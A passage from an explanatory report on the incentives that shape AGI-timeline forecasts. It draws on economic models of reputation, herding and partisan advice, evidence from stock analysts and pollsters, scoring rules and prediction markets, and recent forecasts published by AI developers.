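If we measure time in decades, both precisions in Dora's example equal 1, and the formula becomes α = (√(5 − 4θ) − 1)/2. The table shows how her published date changes while her beliefs stay the same. The last column gives the typical distance between one forecast and the average of many, assuming all forecasters have the same incentives.

| Strength of reputation, θ | Weight on private research, α | Dora's published date | Typical distance from the average |
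|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (contest only) | 0.62 | 2033.8 | 6.2 years |
| 0.25 (honest) | 0.50 | 2035 | 5.0 years |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 2036.3 | 3.7 years |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 2037.9 | 2.1 years |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 2040 | Approaching 0 |

Forecasters report honestly only when the two incentives cancel exactly, which happens here at θ = 0.25. Above θ = 1, they can no longer reveal their exact signals and give vague messages instead. Competition can therefore make a group more honest if its members care a lot about reputation, or less honest if they already exaggerate. For the *Business Week* forecasters of economic growth, Marinovic and colleagues estimated δ at less than 0.01, too small to rule out a pure contest.

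A reader who knew θ could undo the distortion and recover the date Dora's private research pointed to, but in practice the reader would have to guess θ. A published date of 2035 implies that her research pointed to 2031.9 if she cares only about the contest, 2030 if she is honest, and 2026.3 if θ is 0.5. The date she would honestly give ranges only from 2036 to 2033 across these cases, so in this example a wrong guess about her motives causes a limited error for a reader who wants her best estimate.

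### If nobody ever sees the outcome

People who forecast distant arrival dates may retire, or lose their audience, before anyone can check their forecasts. No one can then win a forecasting contest, so reputation is the only incentive left in the model. Marinovic and colleagues conclude that if nobody could observe the outcome and forecasters cared only about reputation, they would always repeat the prior, which is 2040 in Dora's case.

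The audience could judge a forecaster's ability only by how far her research strayed from what everyone expected. Suppose the public expects AGI in 2040 and is typically off by 10 years, while able researchers are typically off by 5 and weak ones by 15. Private research that points to 2040 is then 1.6 times as likely to come from an able researcher as from a weak one. Research that points to 2070 is nearly six times as likely to come from a weak one, because it takes a large error to get that far from 2040 by chance. Every forecaster would therefore want the audience to believe that her research had pointed to 2040. But if everyone published 2040, the audience would learn nothing from the date about AGI or the forecasters.

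This is the most worrying case for AGI forecasts, but the conclusion changes if forecasters know how good they are. An able forecaster who knows her ability gives her research more weight, so her honest dates vary more. With the same figures, able forecasters' honest dates would typically be 8.9 years from 2040, compared with 5.5 for weak forecasters. A date far from 2040 would then be a sign of ability, so weak forecasters would want to give one too. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore expect forecasters to exaggerate if they know their own ability well and to be conservative if they don't.

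*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes a model by Prendergast and Stole in which the effect of reputational concern changes over a career. Managers who know their ability at first overreact to new information, because able people have more reason to act boldly. Later they become reluctant to respond to it, since changing course would suggest that their earlier judgement was wrong. In a later model by Li, a change of mind can instead be a sign of ability, if able experts' information improves faster than other people's. So an AI forecaster who keeps the same date for years may be protecting her reputation, but we can't tell from theory alone whether that would work.

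### Being wrong together

So far Dora's reputation has depended on her own forecast and, at most, the outcome. In Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model, her reputation also depends on whether she agrees with another expert. Two experts answer in turn. Able experts all see the same informative signal, while the others see noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of ability, and the second expert may ignore her own evidence and imitate the first to share the blame if both are wrong.

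An example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all experts are able, and that an able expert's signal is right 80% of the time while any other expert's is right half the time. If the audience assumes that both experts' answers match their signals, it will judge the second expert as follows.

| Result | Chance that the second expert is able |
|---|---|
| Both experts are right | 65% |
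| Only the second is right | 53% |
| Both are wrong | 46% |
| Only the second is wrong | 13% |

The audience rates the second expert higher if her answer matches the first expert's, whether she is right or wrong. If her evidence contradicts the first expert's answer, the two signals cancel and each answer is equally likely to be right. Her rating then averages about 56% if she repeats the first expert's answer, compared with 33% if she disagrees. If able experts instead made independent errors, the first answer would not affect her rating, which would be 62% if she was right and 29% if she was wrong.

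This imitation can also occur without the audience learning the outcome. In the example, agreeing with the first expert is enough to raise the second expert's rating from 50% to 60%, and disagreeing lowers it to 33%. An audience can compare forecasters' AGI dates in the same way, even if it can't check them against events.

The theories differ in what forecasters move towards. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a forecaster moves towards the public expectation even if she publishes first, while in Scharfstein and Stein's, the second expert moves towards the first expert's answer. Marinovic and colleagues add that imitation can occur even when able experts' signals are independent, through a process similar to an informational cascade. Dates that cluster around a prominent early forecast could therefore come from concern for reputation or from ordinary deference. An anonymous survey might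 distinguish the two, because a forecaster who deferred would still give the copied date, while one who was protecting her reputation might give a different one.

### Forecasters who want to be believed

Some forecasters care more about influencing what their audience does than about seeming able. An investor may want others to expect AGI soon, while a critic of the industry may want them to expect it later. Economists call such forecasters partisan. Valsecchi explains the standard model, by Crawford and Sobel, in which an expert knows the truth and a decision-maker acts on what the expert says. If their interests differ, the expert can credibly communicate only which of several ranges contains the truth. The closer their interests are, the narrower these ranges can be.

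Suppose an advocate knows the true date, which the audience thinks is equally likely to be anywhere from 2030 to 2050. He wants the audience to plan for a date two years earlier than the truth, and his loss grows with the square of the gap between the date he wants and the date it plans for. He can send at most two useful messages. He says "early" if the true date is before 2044 and "late" if it is after, and the audience plans for 2037 or 2047. The cutoff is 2044 because at that date he wants the audience to plan for 2042, which is equally far from 2037 and 2047. Although his bias is only two years, he cannot credibly tell the audience whether the date is 2031 or 2043, because it knows he would shift any more precise claim earlier.

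A naive audience would be misled instead. Marinovic and colleagues add a partisan motive to their combined model by having the market reward optimism or pessimism. Forecasts then shift in the rewarded direction, so their errors no longer average zero. Reputation and contests alone don't produce this shift, because they pull early and late forecasters in opposite directions. The shift is larger when forecasters have more precise private information and smaller when public information is more precise.

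Valsecchi describes two remedies for partisan advice. A decision-maker gains from hearing two partisan experts if their biases are opposed. Repeated advice can also keep a partisan honest by making a reputation for telling the truth worth building, but only if the audience checks his claims after each round. Opposed advocates are easy to find for AGI dates, but there are few ways to check their claims.

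### A laboratory test

Researchers can't see the private information of real forecasters, so Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, ran an experiment in which they created that information themselves. Each ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core, whose colours always matched in the informative urn but were unrelated in the uninformative one. A reporter saw the shell of a ball drawn from one of the two urns, without knowing which, and reported its colour. An evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher.

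Blue cores were always more common, and reporters could lie only by calling an orange shell blue. When 60% of cores were blue, an orange shell meant a 67% chance of an orange core, so a trusted reporter was better off telling the truth. When 80% were blue, an orange shell meant only a 43% chance of an orange core. A trusted reporter who saw an orange shell could then expect an estimate of 38% if she lied and said "blue", but only 29% if she truthfully said "orange".

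As the theory predicts, reporters told the truth more often when the core was more uncertain. But they also lied often when six cores in ten were blue, where honesty could have been an equilibrium. In that case, reporters learned to be honest when the human evaluators were replaced with computers that always trusted the reports. When the computers started out agnostic and learned from the reports, reporters behaved much as they had with human evaluators. Part of the lying therefore seems to come from doubt about how the audience will interpret an honest but surprising report.

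The evaluators also made a mistake: they reacted more strongly to a report's accuracy in the setting where lying was more common, which is the reverse of what the theory prescribes. Meloso and colleagues suggest that evaluators confused accuracy with honesty, so that a reporter who lied but happened to match the core looked truthful.

The results are good evidence that people distort information to look competent, because the experimenters knew what each reporter had seen. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is among AI forecasters, who choose among many dates rather than two colours and who may care about the truth for its own sake. The experimenters also revealed the core every time, so they did not test what happens when nobody learns the outcome.

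In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when the outcome is more uncertain, and Nunnari advises evaluators to reward accuracy after the fact. The date of AGI is highly uncertain, so by Ottaviani's advice its forecasters deserve more trust than most, but nobody can yet reward them for accuracy as Nunnari advises.

### Reputation and bold advice

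People with strong reputations might seem freer to disagree with the consensus. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, show why they may be more cautious. An expert recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The safe option reveals nothing about her ability, while the risky one, if the client tries it, visibly succeeds or fails. She recommends the risk only if its chance of success is at least

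L/(G + b + L),

where G is the reputation she gains from a success, L is the reputation she loses from a failure and b is any bonus for success. If G is 1 and L is 2, she needs a 67% chance. For a more eminent expert, G might be only 0.5, because everyone already thinks highly of her, and L might be 3. She would need an 86% chance. A bonus of 1 would lower the first expert's requirement to 50%.

This result depends on failures becoming more damaging, relative to the benefit of successes, as an expert's reputation rises. If successes instead become much more valuable to eminent experts, they take more risks. Lukyanov and Vlasova also expect newcomers to take risks to build a record.

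They model advice rather than dates, but the logic also applies to forecasts. "AGI by 2028" is a risky forecast because people will soon know if it was wrong, while "AGI within a few decades" can't be proved wrong for years. An eminent researcher might choose the vaguer forecast for that reason or because she is uncertain, so her vagueness is weak evidence of concern for reputation.

Experts may also simplify what they know. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models an expert who can either recommend one action for all circumstances or say which circumstances call for which action. A competent expert may choose the blanket recommendation if looking incompetent would damage their reputation enough. An AGI forecaster doing the same would publish "2035" instead of "2031 if investment continues and 2045 if it doesn't". Two forecasters who gave the same simple date might have quite different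 conditions in mind.

An audience can prefer bold claims without encouraging exaggeration. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who must choose between an expert and a quack who knows nothing. The judge's own information rules out some claims. If it rules out only one speaker's claim, she picks the other speaker. If it rules out neither, she favours the more extreme claim. This offsets the greater risk that her information will contradict an extreme claim, so the quack gains nothing by sticking to moderate claims and the expert can safely tell the truth. If the judge instead tossed a coin whenever she couldn't tell the speakers apart, they would again have an incentive to move their claims towards what she expects.

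A journalist choosing which AI forecaster to interview resembles this judge more than the passive audience in Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory. But favouring bold claims helps only if the journalist can rule some of them out. A journalist with no independent information about AGI can't identify a forecaster who is faking expertise, however extreme the date he predicts.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

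AI forecasts break several assumptions of these theories. The reputational theory, for example, treats a forecast as a bare claim that the audience can't verify. Many AI forecasters publish their models, data and reasoning, so a careful audience can judge the work instead of inferring its quality from the predicted date. This should weaken the pull towards the consensus for Cotra or the AI Futures Project, compared with someone who only names a year. The effect may be small when the audience reads only the headline date.

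The theories also assume that the audience agrees on what skill looks like. Some readers of AI forecasts look for technical knowledge of language models, others for a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and others for an understanding of how slowly economies absorb new technology. A date that makes a forecaster look skilled to one of these audiences may make her look naive to another. She could improve her reputation by giving engineers a date closer to 2030 and economists a date closer to 2050.

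Perhaps the most important failure is that there is no common prior. Metaculus participants and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts have medians 18 years apart, so "what everyone expects" depends on whom the forecaster is trying to impress. Hörner and Onuchic discuss a similar result by Gentzkow and Shapiro, in which news outlets that want to seem well informed report what their own audiences already believe. They do so most when the audience has few other sources to check them against.

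If the combined model applies to AI forecasts, concern for reputation would reduce disagreement within each community and increase it between communities. Suppose two forecasters have private research pointing to AGI in 2035, but one's community expects it in 2030 and the other's in 2050. If each shares her community's prior, and the prior and the research are equally precise, their honest forecasts are 2032.5 and 2042.5, ten years apart. If both care enough about reputation for θ to be 0.5, they publish 2031.8 and 2044.5, nearly 13 years apart.

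## How the incentives of AI forecasters differ from those in other fields

A forecaster may gain by herding or by exaggerating, depending on who rewards her and for what. Economists have studied these rewards most closely among stock analysts and economic forecasters, whose forecasts anyone can soon check. AI forecasters who work outside the companies that build AI have different careers, audiences and funders, so this evidence only partly applies to them.

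### The careers of stock analysts

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested whether brokerage analysts herd in their forecasts of company earnings because they fear losing their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after forecasts far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. A new analyst who disagrees with the others therefore has good reason to hide it until she has a reputation. Marinovic and colleagues cite this work and a later study by Clement and Tse as evidence that analysts herd less as they gain experience.

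Employers also reward optimism. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage, but that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. Optimism mattered more and accuracy less when an analyst's own firm had underwritten the company's shares, meaning it had earned fees by selling them to investors. Consistent with this, *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* (Chen and Jiang) found that analysts gave their private information too much weight on average, and more so when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus.

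The overshooting test described earlier shows that analysts on average exaggerate their differences from the consensus rather than herd, despite the penalty for boldness. By one estimate, they exaggerate by a factor of about 2.4, so an analyst whose honest forecast was 10 cents above the consensus would publish one 24 cents above it. The penalty and the exaggeration can both exist if newcomers exaggerate less than their seniors.

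Analysts respond to one another's forecasts. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, separated this influence from news that reaches all analysts at once. When one analyst's new forecast exceeded another's latest, the other analyst raised hers by an average of 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent of difference. Honest learning could justify a response of this size, because in the model of honest forecasters, an analyst who sees an equally good forecast based on separate research should respond by at least half a cent for each cent of difference. Cohn and Juergens found no support for herding or anti-herding driven by career concerns, which is hard to reconcile with the job losses that Hong and colleagues found.

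Recommendations to buy or sell shares seem to follow a different pattern from earnings forecasts. *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2007) found that share prices moved more when analysts revised a recommendation away from the consensus than toward it. This suggests that investors saw recommendations near the consensus as partly copied. One possible reason for the difference is that investors can soon check an earnings forecast against the company's accounts, whereas a "buy" recommendation has no set date for checking it. If so, forecasters may herd more on vague statements such as "AGI is plausible by 2030" than on forecasts of next year's benchmark scores.

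### Economic forecasters and publicity

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) looked for signs that economic forecasters care about their reputations as well as accuracy. If they cared only about accuracy, their age should not affect how far their forecasts are from the consensus. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) describes the test, which used *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992 by 118 economists and 15 statistical models. Forecasts of economic growth were 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus for every ten years of experience. Over thirty years, that adds up to about two-thirds of a point, which is a large difference when growth was often only 2 or 3%.

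Most of this change came from 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names, while forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little. Lamont argued that owners have more to gain from publicity, and that a bad prediction harms a reputation less than a good one helps it. The more radical forecasts were also generally less accurate. By contrast, Marinovic and colleagues report that Clement and Tse found stock analysts' bold forecasts to be more accurate than herding ones, so boldness alone is a poor guide to a forecast's quality.

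Other surveys confirm only part of Lamont's result. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on an anonymous survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got contradictory results. It suggests that a difference in how the two surveys work could explain both findings.

Anonymity, which keeps forecasters from gaining publicity, does not seem to explain the lack of an age effect, because Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, also found none in a survey that prints names. They studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s twice-yearly panel, using forecasts of interest rates from 1982 to 2002 and of the yen from 1989. Their results were consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than forecasters at financial institutions, but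 economists did not become more extreme with age. They mention an anonymous survey that also showed an industry effect but no age effect.

The link between independence and boldness therefore has better support than the one between age and boldness. It still doesn't prove that wanting publicity causes bold forecasts, because an economist with unusual views may find it easier to start a firm than to keep a job at a bank. Some prominent AI forecasters also write under their own names or lead small organisations that benefit from attention. If their dates are bolder than academics', either explanation could apply.

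### Polls that agree too closely

Pollsters differ from other forecasters because sampling theory predicts how much honest polls should disagree. Suppose two candidates are exactly tied and each pollster questions 800 randomly chosen voters. The margin between the candidates in one poll will typically be off by

2 × √(0.25/800) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

Only about 52% of honest polls would then show a lead of less than 2.5 points. If nearly all the published polls did, some pollsters might have withheld unusual results or adjusted their methods until their results looked typical.

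Shortly before the 2024 American presidential election, the analyst Nate Silver made this argument about polls in the swing states. Far more of them showed a near-tie than random sampling would produce. Donald Trump won all seven swing states.

A shared method can produce the same agreement without any herding. Many pollsters weight their respondents so that the sample matches the result of the previous election. If 95% of each party's earlier voters stay loyal, and everyone in the sample voted last time, this removes most of the random variation between polls. The typical error in the margin falls to

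2 × √(0.95 × 0.05/800) ≈ 1.5 percentage points,

and about 90% of polls of a tied race would show a lead of less than 2.5 points. Pollsters who had never seen each other's results could agree this closely. They would also miss in the same direction if a party's voters who answer polls differed from those who don't. The close agreement in 2024 is therefore good evidence that the polls weren't independent random samples, but weaker evidence that pollsters copied one another.

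Two polls of the same voters should differ by only a few points. AGI dates have no equivalent calculation, because there is no theory of how far apart honest dates should be. Two careful people can give dates decades apart because they disagree about what current AI systems lack.

### Five points of comparison

The table compares the usual situation in each field. For forecasts of quantities rather than dates, the last column compares forecasts that are too high with forecasts that are too low.

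| Forecaster | When the outcome arrives | How often the forecast is repeated | Who judges | Who pays | Which error costs the forecaster more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock analyst | Usually within a year | Several times a year, for many companies | Employers and investors | Brokerage firms | Too low, if employers reward optimism |
| Economic forecaster | Six months to two years | At least yearly | Employers, clients and the press | Banks, consultancies and clients | Often similar |
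| Pollster | Days to months | Many times per election | The press, clients and the public | News organisations, campaigns and universities | Similar, unless the client is partisan |
| Weather forecaster | Hours to days | Daily or more often | Weather services and the public | Governments, broadcasters and businesses | Missing a storm |
| AI forecaster, short-range questions | Months to about a year | Several times a year | Platforms, panels, readers and sometimes the forecaster | Philanthropists, research institutes and readers | Similar under a symmetrical score |
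| AI forecaster, arrival dates | Years or decades, perhaps never | Often revised, but resolved at most once | Peers, funders, the press and readers | Philanthropists, research institutes and readers | Depends on the audience |

Repeated outcomes let an audience separate a forecaster's skill from luck. A weather forecaster who gives a daily chance of rain has 730 outcomes after two years. People can then check her calibration, for example whether it rained on about 30% of the days when she gave a 30% chance. An AI forecaster who revises her AGI date twenty times still has at most one outcome to check those forecasts against.

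Calibration is also a low standard. Marinovic and colleagues point out that a weather forecaster could be well calibrated by predicting the long-run frequency of rain every day, without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather. Similarly, an AI forecaster who extends recent trends could look well calibrated on benchmark scores without knowing anything about what would produce AGI.

Long horizons may also encourage herding. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which analysts herded more when forecasting further ahead and when the environment was more uncertain. Forecasts of AGI dates are both long-range and uncertain, so they should be especially vulnerable. However, Marinovic and colleagues also cite a study in which less skilled analysts became bolder as uncertainty increased, so great uncertainty might lead some forecasters to herd and others to depart from the consensus.

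### What the grading of AI 2027 can reward

Short-range AI forecasts now resolve about as quickly as economic ones, which has let some forecasters check longer scenarios in stages. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at "more like 75%".

Measuring the pace gives forecasters credit for being nearly right, which a right-or-wrong grade would not. It also makes a bold forecast less risky, because an early miss doesn't discredit the whole scenario. But the forecasters graded their own predictions, which stock analysts and pollsters usually cannot do. The scenario is public, so readers can repeat the grading, though they might count different predictions or weight them differently.

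A good grade for the scenario's 2025 predictions is only weak evidence that its later dates are right, because those predictions cover a period before the most disputed step, in which AI speeds up its own development enough to bring superintelligence within a year. A forecaster could predict every 2025 benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about AGI by decades.

The project's authors moved their dates earlier in April 2026 and again later that year. After the second move, which other forecasters also made, the blogger Zvi complained that many of them should have made it months before. One blogger's reaction doesn't establish what most readers reward, but criticism of slow revision gives forecasters a reason to respond promptly to news instead of keeping an old date for consistency. Moving a date later can bring the criticism that the original date was a false alarm. Kokotajlo has moved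 his dates in both directions, so any fear of looking inconsistent has not stopped him from revising.

### Erring early and erring late

A forecast that is too early and one that is too late can be proved wrong at the same time. A forecast of AGI in 2030 is visibly wrong once 2030 has passed without it, and a forecast of 2050 is visibly wrong if AGI arrives in 2030. But someone who forecasts 2050 has to wait 20 years longer to be proved right than someone who forecasts 2030.

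Suppose a forecaster plans to retire in fifteen years and gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, so her median is about twenty years away. If she publishes that median, she can't be proved right before she retires, but there is a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by then and show that her date was too late. If she publishes 2030 instead, there is about a 9% chance that AGI will arrive between 2029 and 2031 and make her famous. Otherwise, she will almost certainly be wrong in public. A forecaster who wants attention might accept that gamble, while one who mainly fears embarrassment would prefer the distant date or a vague one.

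The two errors can also have different costs for people who use the forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that a policy designed for very early AGI may prove premature, while waiting for certainty may leave society unprepared. If each year of planning too late costs three times as much as a year of planning too early, the best date to plan for is the one with this probability of AGI arriving before it:

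1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%.

In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A planner for whom preparing too late is worse than preparing too early may do better to prepare for 2029 than for the median year.

A forecaster who worries about the public being unprepared might publish 2029 without explaining that it is a date for planning rather than a best estimate. Marinovic and colleagues note that economists have long known that forecasters will sensibly publish biased forecasts when an error in one direction is worse for them than an error in the other. Weather forecasters also have a reason to bias their forecasts, since people forgive an unnecessary umbrella more readily than an unexpected storm. Publishing a full probability distribution avoids the problem, because readers can then decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters.

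### What pushes AI forecasters together or apart

The small size of the field is well documented. Sarma and colleagues contrast AGI forecasting with weather forecasting, where competing research groups and national agencies have improved their models over decades. In a small field, a forecaster is likely to know the people whose forecasts she criticises, and she may later need their help or a job from them. This plausibly discourages disagreement, but the review provides no direct evidence that it does. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, which counts against strong pressure to conform.

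Cotra and Davidson also had the same funder, since both built their models for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy gave both models prominence, but this doesn't show that it influenced either date. A funder might want grantees to agree with it, or it might choose people who already do, in which case their forecasts would cluster without anyone changing a forecast. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing forecasters' dates before and after they received a grant.

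Undisclosed ties to AI developers are a better-documented problem. Epoch AI, whose data many forecasters use, built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced the performance of its o3 model. This doesn't show that Epoch AI slanted any forecast.

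The evidence that ridicule discourages outlying dates is much weaker. The digital minds survey's organisers suggested that social pressure might stop people from voicing short timelines, but they did not measure this. Published dates for roughly human-level AI run from the late 2020s to 2050 and later, so ridicule has not kept either early or late dates from being published. It could still discourage people from disagreeing with their own group.

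The desire for attention can push forecasts apart. *AI 2027* attracted a great deal of attention, and Sarma and colleagues describe the scenario as the most detailed public account of its position. The suspicion that its authors chose an early date to get attention rests only on argument, and there is some reason to doubt it. Kokotajlo moved his median to a later date while the scenario's title still included 2027, which a forecaster who cared only about publicity would probably have avoided.

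A known position can also make a forecaster reluctant to revise. Forecasters famous for expecting AGI soon may lose followers if they move their date to 2045, and so may famous sceptics who move theirs to 2030. This incentive is again plausible but undocumented for AI dates. A forecaster can also be known as a sceptic without giving a distant date. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models of the current kind cannot reach human-level intelligence. Yet Sarma and colleagues quote him in 2024 as saying that reaching it "will take several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities. The earlier part of that range overlaps with Metaculus's 2032, so he disagrees with other forecasters more about method than about dates.

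### How scoring rules change the incentive

A forecasting platform can reward honesty by committing to a formula in advance. One common formula charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and publishes the probability p expects a penalty of

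0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p².

The penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 70%. If she herds to 50% or exaggerates to 90%, it rises to 0.25. She therefore does best by publishing what she believes, whatever her audience would think of her.

A prize for first place can weaken the incentive to report honestly. Suppose a hundred forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance, and only the one with the best score wins. If 99 of them report 70% and the last reports 71%, she wins outright if the event happens. Her expected score gets slightly worse, but her chance of the prize rises from 1% to 70%. A platform that publishes a leaderboard may create a similar temptation even if it pays nobody, since users may value being at the top.

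A scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts can also reward copying, because anyone who repeats the crowd's forecast will usually score well without doing any research. A platform can discourage this by subtracting the other forecasters' average score, so that someone who repeats the crowd scores close to zero. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, because their own reports don't affect the others' scores.

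These formulas work poorly when the outcome is decades away. Few people will put much effort into a forecast that earns no points until 2050, and Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets tie up a bettor's money until the question resolves. Suppose that in late 2026 a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2050. At 4% interest, 50 cents would grow to about $1.28 over those 24 years. Even someone certain of winning would earn more by leaving the money in the bank.

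In a prediction market, someone who bets that AGI will arrive soon can collect as soon as it does, while someone who bets against it must wait until the contract's deadline. Unless the platform pays interest on the money it holds, people who think the price implies too early a date therefore have less reason to correct it than people who think it implies too late a date. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because someone who expects AGI to bring catastrophe, or to make money unimportant, gains little by winning a bet on its early arrival.

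Sarma and colleagues identify two further problems. A platform needs conditions that somebody can verify, and these usually describe something narrower and easier than AGI as most people understand it, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier. When few people trade, a wealthy participant with a stake in AI companies could move the price for little money to influence public opinion.

Platforms could avoid the long wait by scoring today's forecasts of when AGI will arrive against the consensus a year from now, but this would reward people for predicting one another. Marinovic and colleagues describe earlier work on such incentives, which found that adding forecasters can make the consensus less informative if they give too much weight to what everyone knows. A better approach is to score questions that resolve soon and whose answers bear on AGI, though forecasters could do well on these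 and still be wrong about what the answers imply for AGI.

Paid panels create weaker incentives. A flat fee, such as the small payment to AI Impacts respondents, gives people no reason to misstate their dates or to spend much time on them. Organisers can encourage effort by keeping panellists whose short-range forecasts prove accurate, but they cannot do this for AGI dates, which cannot be checked yet. If they dropped people whose dates seemed unreasonable, they would create the reputational pressure that a panel is meant to avoid.

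### Comparing anonymous with named forecasts

If forecasters shade their published dates to protect their reputations, they should answer differently when nobody will know who they are. A researcher could therefore ask the same people for both an anonymous and a named forecast, and estimate k in

named forecast = consensus + k × (anonymous forecast − consensus).

Suppose the consensus is 2032 and Cleo gives 2044 in an anonymous survey but 2038 under her own name. Her k is 0.5, so she has hidden half of her disagreement. A k of 1 would mean that giving her name made no difference, and a k above 1 would suggest exaggeration. Unlike most of the tests described earlier, this one doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it could work for AGI forecasts.

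The test assumes that anonymous forecasts are honest, but economists' experience gives reasons to doubt this. The Philadelphia survey identifies each participant only by a code number, partly so that people will feel free to give extreme forecasts. But Marinovic and colleagues cite industry experts who say that forecasters often send the survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. Changing them takes effort, and forecasters may worry that the survey's editor will notice the difference. If forecasters submit the same numbers to both, k would be 1 even for someone who herded in both.

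Anonymous forecasters may also be less careful, since they get no credit for success and no blame for failure. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more dispersed in the anonymous Philadelphia survey than in the named *Business Week* survey. This could mean that people herd when they sign their names, that they exaggerate more when they don't, or that anonymity makes them careless. The surveys also had different participants. Marinovic and colleagues suggest removing that difference by matching the people who took part in both.

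Existing AI forecasts differ too much from one another to test whether anonymity affects them. AI Impacts surveys people who have published at research conferences, while most well-known public dates come from a small number of people who chose to publicise them. AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 for an automated coder. These dates are about 14 years apart, but they come from different people, who were forecasting different events at different times. Changing a question's wording alone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, which could easily hide the effect of anonymity.

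Many Metaculus users forecast under pseudonyms, with public records of their scores. A pseudonym protects a forecaster's career, but she may still care about the reputation attached to it, so Metaculus is no substitute for anonymous forecasts.

A new survey could do better by asking everyone the same question at the same time and telling a random half that their names will appear beside their answers. If naming people reduced the proportional spread of their dates by a fifth, about 160 respondents in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the dates are roughly lognormal. AI Impacts' latest survey had 1,580 respondents, so recruiting about 320 is feasible. The researchers would have to recruit only people who had agreed in advance to either condition. Otherwise, people with unusual dates might drop out on learning they would be named, and their absence would make the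 named group look more united.

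## What AI developers gain from the forecasts they publish

Unlike outside forecasters, AI developers can see unreleased models and internal records. They also sell shares and services to people who read their forecasts, and they can change the outcome by deciding how much to spend and when to stop.

AI developers only partly control the outcomes they forecast. OpenAI could delay one model whenever it chose, but this did not leave most of the chips idle. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model after finding in August 2026 that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips OpenAI assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

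### What developers have said

OpenAI was early to publish dates. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive said the company was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The Information attributes a more exact date, March 2028, to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI repeated that date in September 2026 and says the system would work under human supervision. Fortune (2026) adds that the system could set its own research questions.

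Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that there was a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. He called this a reluctant view based on public information. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports his estimate of 30% by 2027.

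Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, extends the trend in METR's time horizons and concludes that in 2027 AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks, "if this trend holds". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, has said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, advanced more slowly than he expected.

| Who | When | Event | Date | Kind of statement |
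|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | Company goal |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 | Personal probability |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | AI does tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | Extrapolation of a trend |

The three dates all fall in 2027 or 2028, but they aren't estimates of the same thing. If Clark's probability rises evenly through 2028, it passes 50% around the end of August, five months after OpenAI's date for a less independent system. The two could be consistent, but OpenAI's date is a goal, and a company may announce a goal that it thinks it has only a 30% chance of meeting.

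Anthropic's forecast is also easier to meet than it sounds. If the 50% time horizon doubles every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach about 630 hours by the end of 2027, or nearly 16 working weeks. If doubling slows to the older rate of once every seven months, the horizon will still reach about 115 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Anthropic would be right in both cases, although nobody can yet reliably measure such long horizons.

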